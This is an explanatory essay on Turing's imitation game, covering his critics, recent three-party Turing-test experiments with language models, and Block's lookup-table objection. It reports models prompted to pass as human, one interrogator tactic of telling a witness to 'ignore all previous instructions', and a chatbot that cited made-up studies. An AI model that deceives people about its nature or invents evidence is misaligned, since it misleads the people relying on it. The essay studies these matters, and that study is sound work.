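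The reasoning behind the example seems to be that a candidate who has learnt the subject "parrot fashion" has replies only to the questions he expects, so an examiner who bases each new question on the last answer will soon ask one he has no reply to. A candidate who keeps answering well must therefore be doing something other than repeating what he has memorised. If the examiner can choose from a hundred sensible questions at each turn, five turns allow 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, different examinations, which is ten times the number of binary digits Turing expected a successful machine to need. A machine of the size he expected could not store a reply for the end of each examination, although an imaginary machine with unlimited storage could.

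Descartes proposed a similar language test in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He allowed that someone might build a machine that uttered words, but not one that could arrange them into a fitting reply to whatever was said to it, as even the dullest people can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darren Abramson has presented archival evidence that Turing knew of this test by 1950. Gonçalves writes in *Can machines think?* that Turing had read and annotated the passages of Descartes in Jefferson's oration.

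Descartes trusted conversation as a test of reason because he was sure that no machine could pass it. Someone who trusts it on those grounds and then meets a machine that passes could decide that conversation is a weaker sign of reason than Descartes supposed, rather than that the machine has a mind. Turing kept the test but did not share Descartes's certainty, so he needs other grounds for trusting it. Our experience of testing people provides only some of them. We know that students who pass exams without understanding the subject have mostly crammed, and that follow-up questions expose cramming. A machine might pass without understanding in some way that no student ever has, and nobody knows in advance whether the same questions would expose it.

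Mays thought the sonnet dialogue was irrelevant. Thoughts and feelings might produce a sonnet, he wrote, but so might a bank of relays, or a regiment of monkeys hammering on typewriters. The relays are a better example than the monkeys, which could not go on to defend the sonnet under questioning. Mays also took from Locke and Descartes the case of a parrot that "talked and argued like a man", and said we would be reluctant to attribute conscious thought to it. His parrot differs from the one in Turing's phrase, since a bird that argues can deal with follow-up questions. Our reluctance must come from what we already believe about parrots, and we might lose it after a long conversation with this one.

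As Turing claimed, follow-up questions can distinguish understanding from memorised answers. They do not test for the feeling Jefferson demanded, because the witness can answer them without caring about the poem.

### A method that is "really rather base"

People often told Turing that a machine might do all the things he mentioned but would never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or learn from experience. He thought they had generalised from the small, single-purpose machines they had seen. He said that people who claim machines cannot make mistakes confuse two kinds of error. A machine that follows its instructions perfectly makes no "errors of functioning", but it can still make "errors of conclusion". A machine instructed to generalise from past cases, for example, will sometimes print something false even though it carries out every step as designed.

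Such critics were little impressed by a description of how a machine might acquire one of the missing abilities. They thought the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", was "really rather base". Their complaint has two premises, that every method a machine uses is mechanical and that no mechanical method is thinking. Without learning anything about the method, the critic can conclude from these that no machine thinks, so Turing had reason to suspect a prejudice. If physiologists one day describe a mechanical method by which the brain does arithmetic, the same critic will have to say that people who do arithmetic are not thinking.

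Turing also guessed at the source of the prejudice. In *OK computer*, Schaffer describes Turing's prediction that the new computers would take over the routine work of their attendants and then that of their masters. Turing expected the masters to defend themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". This may be true of some masters, but it doesn't show whether their belief is correct.

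Mays made a version of the complaint that considers the machine's method. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it", he wrote, and his example was a man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page. The man gets the right answer without exercising judgement. We say this because his choice has no connection with the form of the horses and he could not expect to repeat his success, not because pins are mechanical. This objection is sound, and it applies to people as much as to machines.

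Mays's other example is less convincing. A logical machine is given the premises "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining". It lists the four combinations of rain or no rain with a wet or dry street, strikes out the three that conflict with a premise, and prints the remaining one, rain and a wet street. Mays held that this was only classification and sorting, and that "insight does not come in at all". But the machine's output depends on the premises, and its method works for any premises of the same form, neither of which is true of the pin. A person who solves a puzzle by crossing out possibilities is also sorting, and we do not usually deny that he is thinking. Mays needed to say what insight adds to such a procedure. He partly did so by arguing that a string of symbols is meaningless until someone interprets it, so that a calculating machine has a capacity for thought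 only "by proxy".

### Rules and meanings at Manchester

Turing had already heard that argument from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to a chair of social studies at Manchester. On 27 October 1949 the university's philosophy seminar discussed "the mind and the computing machine". The speakers included Turing, Polanyi, Jefferson, Max Newman, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet and the physiologist J. Z. Young. Jack Copeland later published the minutes as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others.

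Polanyi objected that what he called the semantic function cannot be formalised. In a fuller statement from his later book *Personal Knowledge*, quoted in *Michael Polanyi* (Blum, 2010), he argues that a system of symbols and rules works as a deductive system only if its operator knows what the symbols mean, understands the axioms to assert something and accepts the proofs as demonstrating something. The clerk who adds 36 and 59 in a script he cannot read follows every rule but meets none of these conditions. In Polanyi's view, more rules would not help the clerk, because he would have to understand those as well.

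He also told the meeting that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to discover the programme put into even quite a simple machine. In 1950 Turing gave an example, a small programme he had set up on the Manchester computer using 1,000 units of storage. It took in one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

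The example shows that our failure to find the rules behind a piece of behaviour is not evidence that it has none. Polanyi could accept this, because he claimed that understanding a rule is different in kind from following one, and a programme with hidden rules does not affect that claim. In *Personal Knowledge* he dismissed the test as a question about whether a machine could deceive us about its nature as successfully as a person could.

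Emmet said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied by describing how he does an addition on the blackboard. He may follow his method consciously while a neural mechanism he is unaware of is also at work, and he wanted to keep the two separate. On this account, a process can be mechanical at one level and conscious reasoning at another, as it presumably is when a pupil carries the 1. This removes one reason for denying that machines think, but it gives no reason to believe that a computer has anything like the conscious level.

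Turing said that a machine that arrived at a contradiction could go back and look for what had led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this kind of thing. According to the minutes, Turing answered, "Yes – mathematicians."

Polanyi and Turing's other critics could also appeal to mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing's own 1936 result applies directly to machines: for any given machine, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Polanyi thought Gödel had shown that the mind can reflect on rules from outside them. Newman replied that a machine could construct Gödel's unprovable statements, because the procedure follows a definite rule. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper.

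Turing replied in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect free from the limits that mathematics places on machines. A person who finds a question that a machine can't answer feels superior, but only to that machine, and another machine may be able to answer it. This reply defeats the argument that mathematics has already shown people to be different from machines, but it doesn't show that the two are the same.

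### What an imitation carries over

Turing's confidence that a machine could do well in the game rested on the universality of digital computers. His simplest example was a wheel with three positions. It moves to the next position every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and in one position a lamp lights. A small table gives the next position for every combination of current position and lever setting. A computer that stores this table can report, second by second, whether the lamp is lit, and someone who sees only the reports cannot tell the computer from the wheel.

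Turing accepted that the nervous system does not move in discrete steps. He considered the differential analyser, a calculating machine whose parts vary continuously. If an interrogator asks it for the value of π, its answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly what it will be. But the computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator will find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

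The argument that these examples support has two premises:

1. Given enough storage and speed, a digital computer can reproduce the answers of any machine that moves between definite states, provided its programmer has that machine's table.
2. Where the brain differs from such a machine, the computer can still give the right sort of answer, so that an interrogator cannot exploit the difference.

It follows that some programme would make a computer converse as a person does. To conclude that the computer would think, Turing needs a further premise, that whatever converses as a thinking person does is also thinking, and universality does not support that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who believes that only continuous systems can think may accept everything Turing says about the differential analyser and still conclude that the test is no good. It suggests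 asking such a person why continuity should matter. The physicist Donald MacKay accepted that a machine could converse as a person does, but did not accept the further premise. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, he summarised his view in 1953 that an artificial organism can in principle meet any test of mentality based only on its activity, but that this does not guarantee that it has a mind.

Turing's two examples also differ in how the computer does the imitating. The computer that imitates the wheel goes through three states in the same order and for corresponding reasons, though it has no spokes and lights no lamp. The computer that imitates the analyser chooses among five stored numbers instead of calculating π. If a computer imitated a brain in the first way, a functionalist would have reason to say that it thinks, because its states would be organised as the brain's are. She would have no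 such reason if the computer only produced answers of the right sort, but the interrogator would see the same typed replies in both cases.

Mays complained that "mimic" was the wrong word, since mimicry is deliberate imitation. He argued that the machine only carries out instructions that a programmer got from a clerk, and that we might as well say a pianola, which plays from a perforated roll, mimics a pianist. He called the analogy precise, but it fails because a pianola can play only the tune on its roll, while the clerk's instructions, once inside the machine, give correct sums for numbers that neither the clerk nor the programmer had considered.

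### Lady Lovelace, the child and the onion

Many of Turing's contemporaries thought that a machine's programmer has already worked out whatever the machine appears to work out. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, originates nothing and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Douglas Hartree quoted her in 1949 and added that the designer and operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained in 1887 that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems".

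Gonçalves argues that Hartree's public remarks in 1946 helped turn Turing's attention to machines that learn. In his lecture of February 1947, Turing agreed that machines carry out their instructions, but asked whether people must always work out the jobs in detail first. He gave his fullest answer in 1950 with the child machine. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so someone might be able to programme an imitation of it and then teach it. Events shortly before a punishment signal would become less likely to recur, and events before a reward more likely. Turing said that defining punishment and reward this way did not presuppose feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his methods too unorthodox to count the experiment a success.

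Turing knew that it sounds paradoxical for a machine to change its own rules. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while less important ones change, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it.

Hartree's remark does not apply to a machine that learns in this way, because nobody did the relevant thinking beforehand. Hartree himself had allowed that machines might one day learn, and Turing said he thoroughly agreed. Mays, however, suspected that a child's mind has more structure than a notebook, and he observed that a machine with a programme in it already has innate ideas, "inserted not by a benevolent Deity, but by a human programmer". That is a fair point, but a child also starts with an inheritance it did not choose. The larger gap in Turing's reply is that, although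 he showed that the results need not be the programmer's thinking, he left open whether they are the machine's thinking or nobody's.

Turing had also answered Lovelace by saying that machines often took him by surprise. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues objected in 2001 that a machine which surprises us because we calculated carelessly has not originated anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that people originate something in nearly every conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the occasion, and that a machine must do the same in the imitation game. But the game does not test for what Peirce found missing, because the interrogator asks all the questions and a machine that never raised a problem of its own could still do well.

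Turing compared the mind to an onion whose skins are the mental operations we can explain mechanically. He was replying to people who say, each time an operation is explained, that the real mind is something else. Jefferson had done this at Manchester, where he admitted that the respiratory system is mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". If every later admission takes the same form, "the real mind" means whatever nobody has explained so far, and it covers less with each success in physiology. This is a fair criticism of that way of arguing, but it does not show that nothing would be left once every skin was removed, which Turing raised only as a possibility.

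The comparison also works only if each skin can be removed without changing the rest, which Mays doubted. He cited the Gestalt psychologists, who held that we perceive and think in wholes that are more than the sum of their parts, and physiologists who thought the nervous system worked the same way. At the Manchester meeting, Young had similarly said that memory seemed to belong to the brain as a whole rather than to any particular part. But a system can work as a whole and still be entirely mechanical, so Mays's point is a stronger objection to the method of peeling than to the conclusion.

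Turing described his onion analogy and his comparison between fertile minds and atomic piles as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as proofs. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his views would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment.

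## Have machines passed Turing's test, and did opinion change as he predicted?

No machine had passed Turing's test by the end of the twentieth century. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in a competition that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The Arabic news site Elaph reports that the philosopher Markus Pantsar considers this unfair, because people expect such a boy to write faulty English. Language models have since done much better under stricter conditions.

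### A three-party test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report on an imitation game played by 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had circulated a first version of the results in early 2025. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with another participant on one side and a machine on the other, and could send each of them short typed messages for up to five minutes. The interrogator then had to say which was the human, why they thought so, and how confident they were.

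Jones and Bergen tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, they added GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Short instructions told the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The instructions also supplied things a human participant would know, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

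The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

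Interrogators who guessed blindly would choose the machine half the time. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, which means they judged it to be human more often than they did the real person. The case for LLaMa is weaker, because undergraduates chose it in 49 games out of 108, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 55%. Jones and Bergen point out that the same interrogators usually recognised ELIZA, so they were paying some attention. But ELIZA is very crude, and someone who can spot it might still miss a modest difference between LLaMa and a person.

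Without the persona, undergraduates picked the real human in more than 70% of games against either model, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants, who played 396 games, each fixed at 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%, although they exchanged nearly three times as many messages with each witness as in the first test. The models' success therefore does not seem to depend on hurrying the interrogator. But all the new participants came from Prolific, whose users had been easier to fool than undergraduates the first time.

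### How close this comes to Turing's game

In 1950 Turing predicted that an average interrogator would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Both models exceeded that figure even without the persona, so the forecast came true about 25 years late. It also took a much bigger machine than he expected. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and even at one binary digit each, they would need about 400 times the storage he allowed for.

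Jones and Bergen compared the machine directly with a person who was telling the truth. They did not run the version in which a man poses as a woman, which sets the standard for the machine on Copeland's reading. Their standard is probably harder, since a man imitating a woman would presumably fool the interrogator less than half the time.

Fifteen minutes with one interrogator is still much less demanding than the repeated questioning by a jury that Turing described in 1952. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. They found no sign that people who knew more about language models, or used them more often, were better at recognising them.

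The persona raises a different doubt, because Turing did not want a machine's builders to do too much of its work. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a 1951 text in which Turing considered a machine that learns from experience. He warned that its teachers could easily arrange its experiences to build a structure they had planned in advance, which would be "a gross form of cheating" and almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. He also expected that a machine that had learnt as a child learns would make human mistakes without special coaching, and the persona looks like such coaching.

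Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions and that developers could train the same manner into a model, making the prompt unnecessary. Their answer is partly reasonable, because the prompt describes a character but does not supply the replies. The model still has to produce what such a person would say to questions that nobody foresaw. But someone other than the model had worked out which character would be convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

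Gonçalves thinks it is a mistake to take the game so literally. He reads it as a thought experiment whose conditions Turing kept changing to suit his argument. He had already concluded in 2024 that language models pass, because they acquire their abilities by learning rather than from hand-written rules. Turing may well have hoped to see machines learn this way, but an interrogator cannot find out how a machine acquired its abilities just by asking it questions.

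### What the interrogators went by

In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked for knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Some of the least effective questions were about human experiences, perhaps because models' training text contains so many descriptions of them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried this, though, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway.

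Interrogators most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing error, or on the flow of the conversation, and many said only that they had a feeling. A witness's lack of knowledge about something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging the witness human. Turing had foreseen that a machine would need to make deliberate errors in arithmetic, and a language model similarly has to avoid showing too much knowledge. Some interrogators judged even ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

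Jones and Bergen infer that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, and that this idea has changed now that people expect computers to be good at mathematics. This would explain how a machine can seem more human than real people. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who had no persona to play, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy nineteen-year-old.

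The results are good evidence that a language model can keep up a short, sociable conversation with a stranger who is trying to catch it out, but much weaker evidence about reasoning. In the five-minute games, each witness and interrogator typically exchanged eight messages, which left time for perhaps four questions. Turing's imaginary examiner needed about that many to examine a single line of a sonnet, and hardly any interrogators tried that kind of questioning.

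### The use of words and educated opinion

Turing's second forecast was that the use of words and general educated opinion would change enough that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that only the use of words has changed. In the 1950s "thinking machine" was nearly a contradiction in terms, and an American dictionary of 1958 included "unintelligent" in one of its definitions of "machine". Few people now believe that a computer cannot think simply because it is a machine. People ask language models for advice and treat the answers as they would an expert's, mostly without wondering whether the program is intelligent.

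Rapaport calls someone who treats a model in this way a credulous judge. Anyone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search is one, often without realising it. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, the summary merged two people of that name into one man, a comedian and professor of technology policy. An incredulous judge checks the model against a list of abilities that intelligence seems to require. Rapaport's list has 18 entries, including making its own plans, acting without a prompt, caring about the truth and keeping an organised model of the world. He believes that language models lack many of these abilities, but he sees no scientific reason why future systems must lack them. He concludes that educated opinion is at the very least divided.

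Rapaport's evidence that the use of words has changed is mostly about how people behave. People can consult a program as they would an expert without saying that it thinks, and Rapaport himself remarks that smartphones are not really smart. People can also start using a word for machines without changing their beliefs about them.

Rapaport's list also has problems. He holds that a judge should go by a system's output, regardless of how it was produced. Yet he discounts language models' apparent inferences because no reasoning module lies behind them, and he wonders whether the models' questions come from "real curiosity". A judge who saw only the output could not raise either objection. Several other entries rely on descriptions of models from 2023, and Rapaport admits that the models' abilities advance almost daily.

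### The argument in *Nature*

Some educated people have changed their minds. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the title question of their February *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four are a computer scientist, a linguist and two philosophers at the University of California San Diego. The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

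They assume that human beings have general intelligence, and ask for a comparison without bias towards our own species. As evidence, the passage reproduced in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites GPT-4.5's 73%, literary texts that readers preferred to the work of human experts, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

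The 73% result is the weakest evidence for their conclusion. It depends on the persona, and the researchers who obtained it doubt that they were measuring intelligence directly. The mathematics is far better evidence, because a machine can't solve an olympiad problem by imitating casual speech.

How much follows from Chen and colleagues' comment depends on what they mean by intelligence. In the opening, reprinted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), they describe Turing's game as a test of whether machines could display a "flexible, general cognitive competence". If intelligence is that kind of competence, performance across many fields is the right evidence for it. But someone who thinks a system must also understand what it is doing could agree with the whole comment and still deny that the models think.

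In a passage quoted in the online notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues also complain that sceptics' hypotheses "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what machines have already achieved. Turing made much the same complaint with his onion analogy. This complaint does not answer Jefferson's demand that a machine feel emotions, because medals are not evidence of feeling.

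One published reply objects to the comparison made by Chen and colleagues, who treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their output. According to the reply, people got the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose workings they still do not fully understand, whereas engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next token. The objection has some force, because being built to continue human text could explain a program's intelligent-looking answers in a way that does not apply to a person's. But knowing the general principle does not reveal what happens inside a particular model, and the reply acknowledges that the models are internally very complex. Rapaport makes the related point that he is both firing neurons and writing an essay.

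The exchange is a small piece of evidence about Turing's second forecast. In 2026 four academics said in a leading journal that machines are generally intelligent, but they had to argue for the claim, and others contradicted them.

### Whether readers see what they expect

Turing remarked in 1948 that whether something strikes us as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, looked for this effect in readers. They gave 129 students in China two passages on how family upbringing affects children's critical thinking. A chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu wrote the first, and a student wrote the second. The researchers considered the chatbot's passage clear and orderly but short of real evidence, and the student's lively but badly argued. Participants scored the logical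 argument of each passage from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, though about nine in ten later guessed correctly which was the AI's.

Seventy students gave the human passage the higher score, 33 preferred the AI's, and 26 scored them equally. Readers who preferred the AI passage praised its evidence, including studies the chatbot had made up. Readers who preferred the human one found the AI passage illogical and mistook the student's fluency for good argument. In a second, larger group, readers' opinions of the logic of AI writing in general were a better predictor of which passage they preferred than their opinions of its style or creativity. Cun and colleagues conclude that readers judge the logic of such a text largely by what they already believe about machines.

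Their experiment does not quite establish that. The first group gave their opinions of AI writing only after they had scored both passages, so a disappointing passage may have lowered their opinion of AI, rather than their opinion lowering its score. The researchers also did not vary what they told readers about who wrote each passage. If they had told half the readers that the student's passage came from a chatbot, any fall in its score would have shown prejudice directly.

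In the published figures for the second group, readers who scored the AI passage higher had a lower opinion of AI's logic in general (3.46 on a six-point scale) than those who scored the passage lower (3.76). But Cun and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, so the column headings may be swapped.

Eighty of the 129 students had heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument. They scored the human passage lower than the other students did, with an average of 3.78 against 4.20, but the two groups scored the AI passage nearly the same. The lecture may not explain the difference, because the students who heard it were undergraduates and the others were graduates.

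### A test without an interrogator

Passing the test has settled little because the two sides never agreed on what it would prove. A behaviourist who thinks such conversation is all there is to thinking should now accept that some machines think, or else demand a longer conversation. Everyone else can accept the result and still ask how the machine produced its answers, which the interrogator cannot find out under Turing's rules.

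Pantsar objects that Turing's test puts too much weight on deceiving a judge. He accepts that intelligent behaviour may include deception but denies that deception is its essence. He proposes a community-based test, in which researchers place an AI system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling the members. After some time, the researchers check whether the members have discovered that one of them is a machine. Pantsar wants intelligence assessed in the settings where people use it, and hopes that developers would then try to make their systems useful instead of good at passing as human.

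His test would remedy one weakness of Jones and Bergen's, because mathematicians who work with a colleague for months see a great deal of reasoning and are trained to judge it. But they would not be looking for a machine, so they might miss signs that an interrogator would catch. A system could also give itself away by being too good, proving theorems much faster than any person can. Turing noticed the same problem with his own game. The mathematicians would also still see only what the system wrote.

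Pantsar expects AI systems to become indistinguishable from people under any test. He therefore favours laws requiring these systems to disclose that they are AI, so that somebody is accountable for what they publish. His own test would be hard to run under such a law, since it works only if the community does not know that the system is an AI.

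## Could a machine give every right answer without thinking?

The interrogator in Turing's game sees only typed replies, so a machine could in principle win with replies someone had prepared in advance. The information theorist Claude Shannon and the AI pioneer John McCarthy raised this possibility in 1956. They imagined a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". After each remark, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far in a kind of dictionary and prints the reply it finds there. Shannon and McCarthy thought such a machine would satisfy what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking, but not our ordinary idea of it. Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper that several philosophers later rediscovered the objection, and that it is usually credited to Ned Block, who published his version in 1981.

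### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first made the view he wanted to refute as strong as he could. If being intelligent means passing Turing's test, a machine's intelligence depends on how gullible the interrogator is. Block therefore dropped the interrogator and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, granting for the sake of argument that a behaviourist could define "sensible". He specified a capacity because a paralysed person, or a clever one with reasons to act stupid, can have it without showing it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

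The standard objections to behaviourism do not affect this definition. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how someone with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it. Block's machine is meant to do just that. It works as follows:

1. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the second party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and an hour leaves time for only so many.
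2. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give them the personality of one definite person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, prints its fourth sentence, and continues in this way until the hour is up.

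This machine has the capacity the definition requires, since it has a reply to anything the interrogator could type. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it there. He concludes that the definition is false and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

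Block argues that psychologism is not prejudiced against minds unlike our own, though it may sound so. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours. He would count them as intelligent, because psychologism rules out at least one kind of process but does not require any particular kind.

Block also denies giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but once we learn his method, we stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence. Likewise, a two-way radio gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end hears the questions. Block's machine differs from Jones and the radio because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The capacity to reply therefore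 belongs to the machine itself, which is why the machine is a problem for the behaviourist.

Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had been produced by a cosmic accident instead of by programmers, because its processing is too elementary. It lacks a "richness" that may have to do with learning and with general principles of problem solving, though he admits that he cannot say much more about it. He compares himself to someone who has no theory of life but can still reject a definition of it that implies paper clips are alive. The comparison is fair when the machine is a lookup table, but it helps much less in judging a machine whose processing is complicated and poorly understood.

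A behaviourist might instead look for a fault in the machine's conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. Block himself considered one possible fault, that the machine cannot discuss this morning's news. He answered that an intelligent person can be just as out of touch, as Robinson Crusoe was. He also imagined a robot whose table covers sights and sounds as well as typed words. If its eyes deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures are possible in a given time, and programmers could in principle prepare a response to each. The robot could then talk sensibly about what was in front of it, and we would have to look inside to learn that it was using a table.

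### How large the table would be

Suppose the interrogator types 150 words, which takes a few minutes, and has only ten plausible choices at each word. He can then produce 10¹⁵⁰ different inputs, and a complete table needs an entry for every one. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could hold one entry, the table would require the atoms of about 10⁷⁰ universes.

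Block discussed even larger numbers. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. The programmers can save space by preparing only one reply to each remark and storing the conversations as a tree, where a shared opening is stored once. But if the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, the tree still ends in (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

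Block suggested other ways to make the machine smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. The programmers could also set a lower standard for the machine's answers, since real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. A fairly small set of trees might do as well as most people if the machine also used tricks like ELIZA's. Block conceded that these measures only postpone the explosion in size, because "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

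### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Max Newman raised a related difficulty in the 1952 radio discussion. He said it would take an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester computer analyse every possible variation of a game of chess and find the best move, "if you didn't mind its taking thousands of millions of years". Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in "this time factor". He added that if we didn't already know that brains do these things in a reasonable time, we might think it hopeless to try with a machine.

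Proudfoot cites this exchange as evidence that Turing knew of the lookup-table objection. The evidence is weak, because Newman's routine works out its moves, and neither man asked whether a machine that merely looked them up would be thinking. The exchange does show that Turing was interested in what machines could do within a reasonable time.

Copeland defends Turing by arguing that the objection shows only that there is a possible world, very different from ours, in which something plays the imitation game satisfactorily without thinking. A definition has to hold in every possible world. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, no possible world contains a married bachelor. Turing was not offering a definition, so his principle had to be true only in the actual world. Proudfoot likewise protects her own account of Turing by adding the words "in the actual world". She also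 quotes Block's 1995 admission that his machine "is only logically possible, not physically possible".

Block answered that a merely possible case is enough to refute a definition. He argued that nobody could discover by experiment that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies, so behaviourists must intend this as a claim about the concept. He also considered a behaviourist who calls it a law of psychology. If the machine is impossible, it is because physics limits how much information a given space can store and how fast signals can travel. In a world with different physics, people might have our psychology and still be able to build the machine, so the supposed law would be false there.

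Copeland and Block can both be right. Block's machine refutes the view that thinking is just the capacity to reply sensibly, but it doesn't refute the claim that, in the actual world, anything that passes a demanding test thinks. Anyone who makes that claim still has to show that no other unthinking machine could pass, including one small enough to build.

### What a long test can rule out

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a real test can reveal whether a machine depends on stored replies. He adds to Block's definition the condition that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The interrogator then has to establish that the machine has a general ability and that it meets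 this condition.

Shieber's model for this is the interactive proof, a method from theoretical computer science. In one example, a verifier takes two large networks, secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks a prover which of the two it came from. When the networks differ in structure, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one was picked. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. The verifier never gets a complete proof, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test.

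The same reasoning applies to conversation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of remarks. The interrogator tries k sequences, chosen at random, and the machine does well on more than three quarters of them. The probability of such a lucky result is less than

e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So the interrogator can infer a general ability from a sample. A machine that needed replies only to the questions in the sample could store them easily, but the number of replies it needs for half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length.

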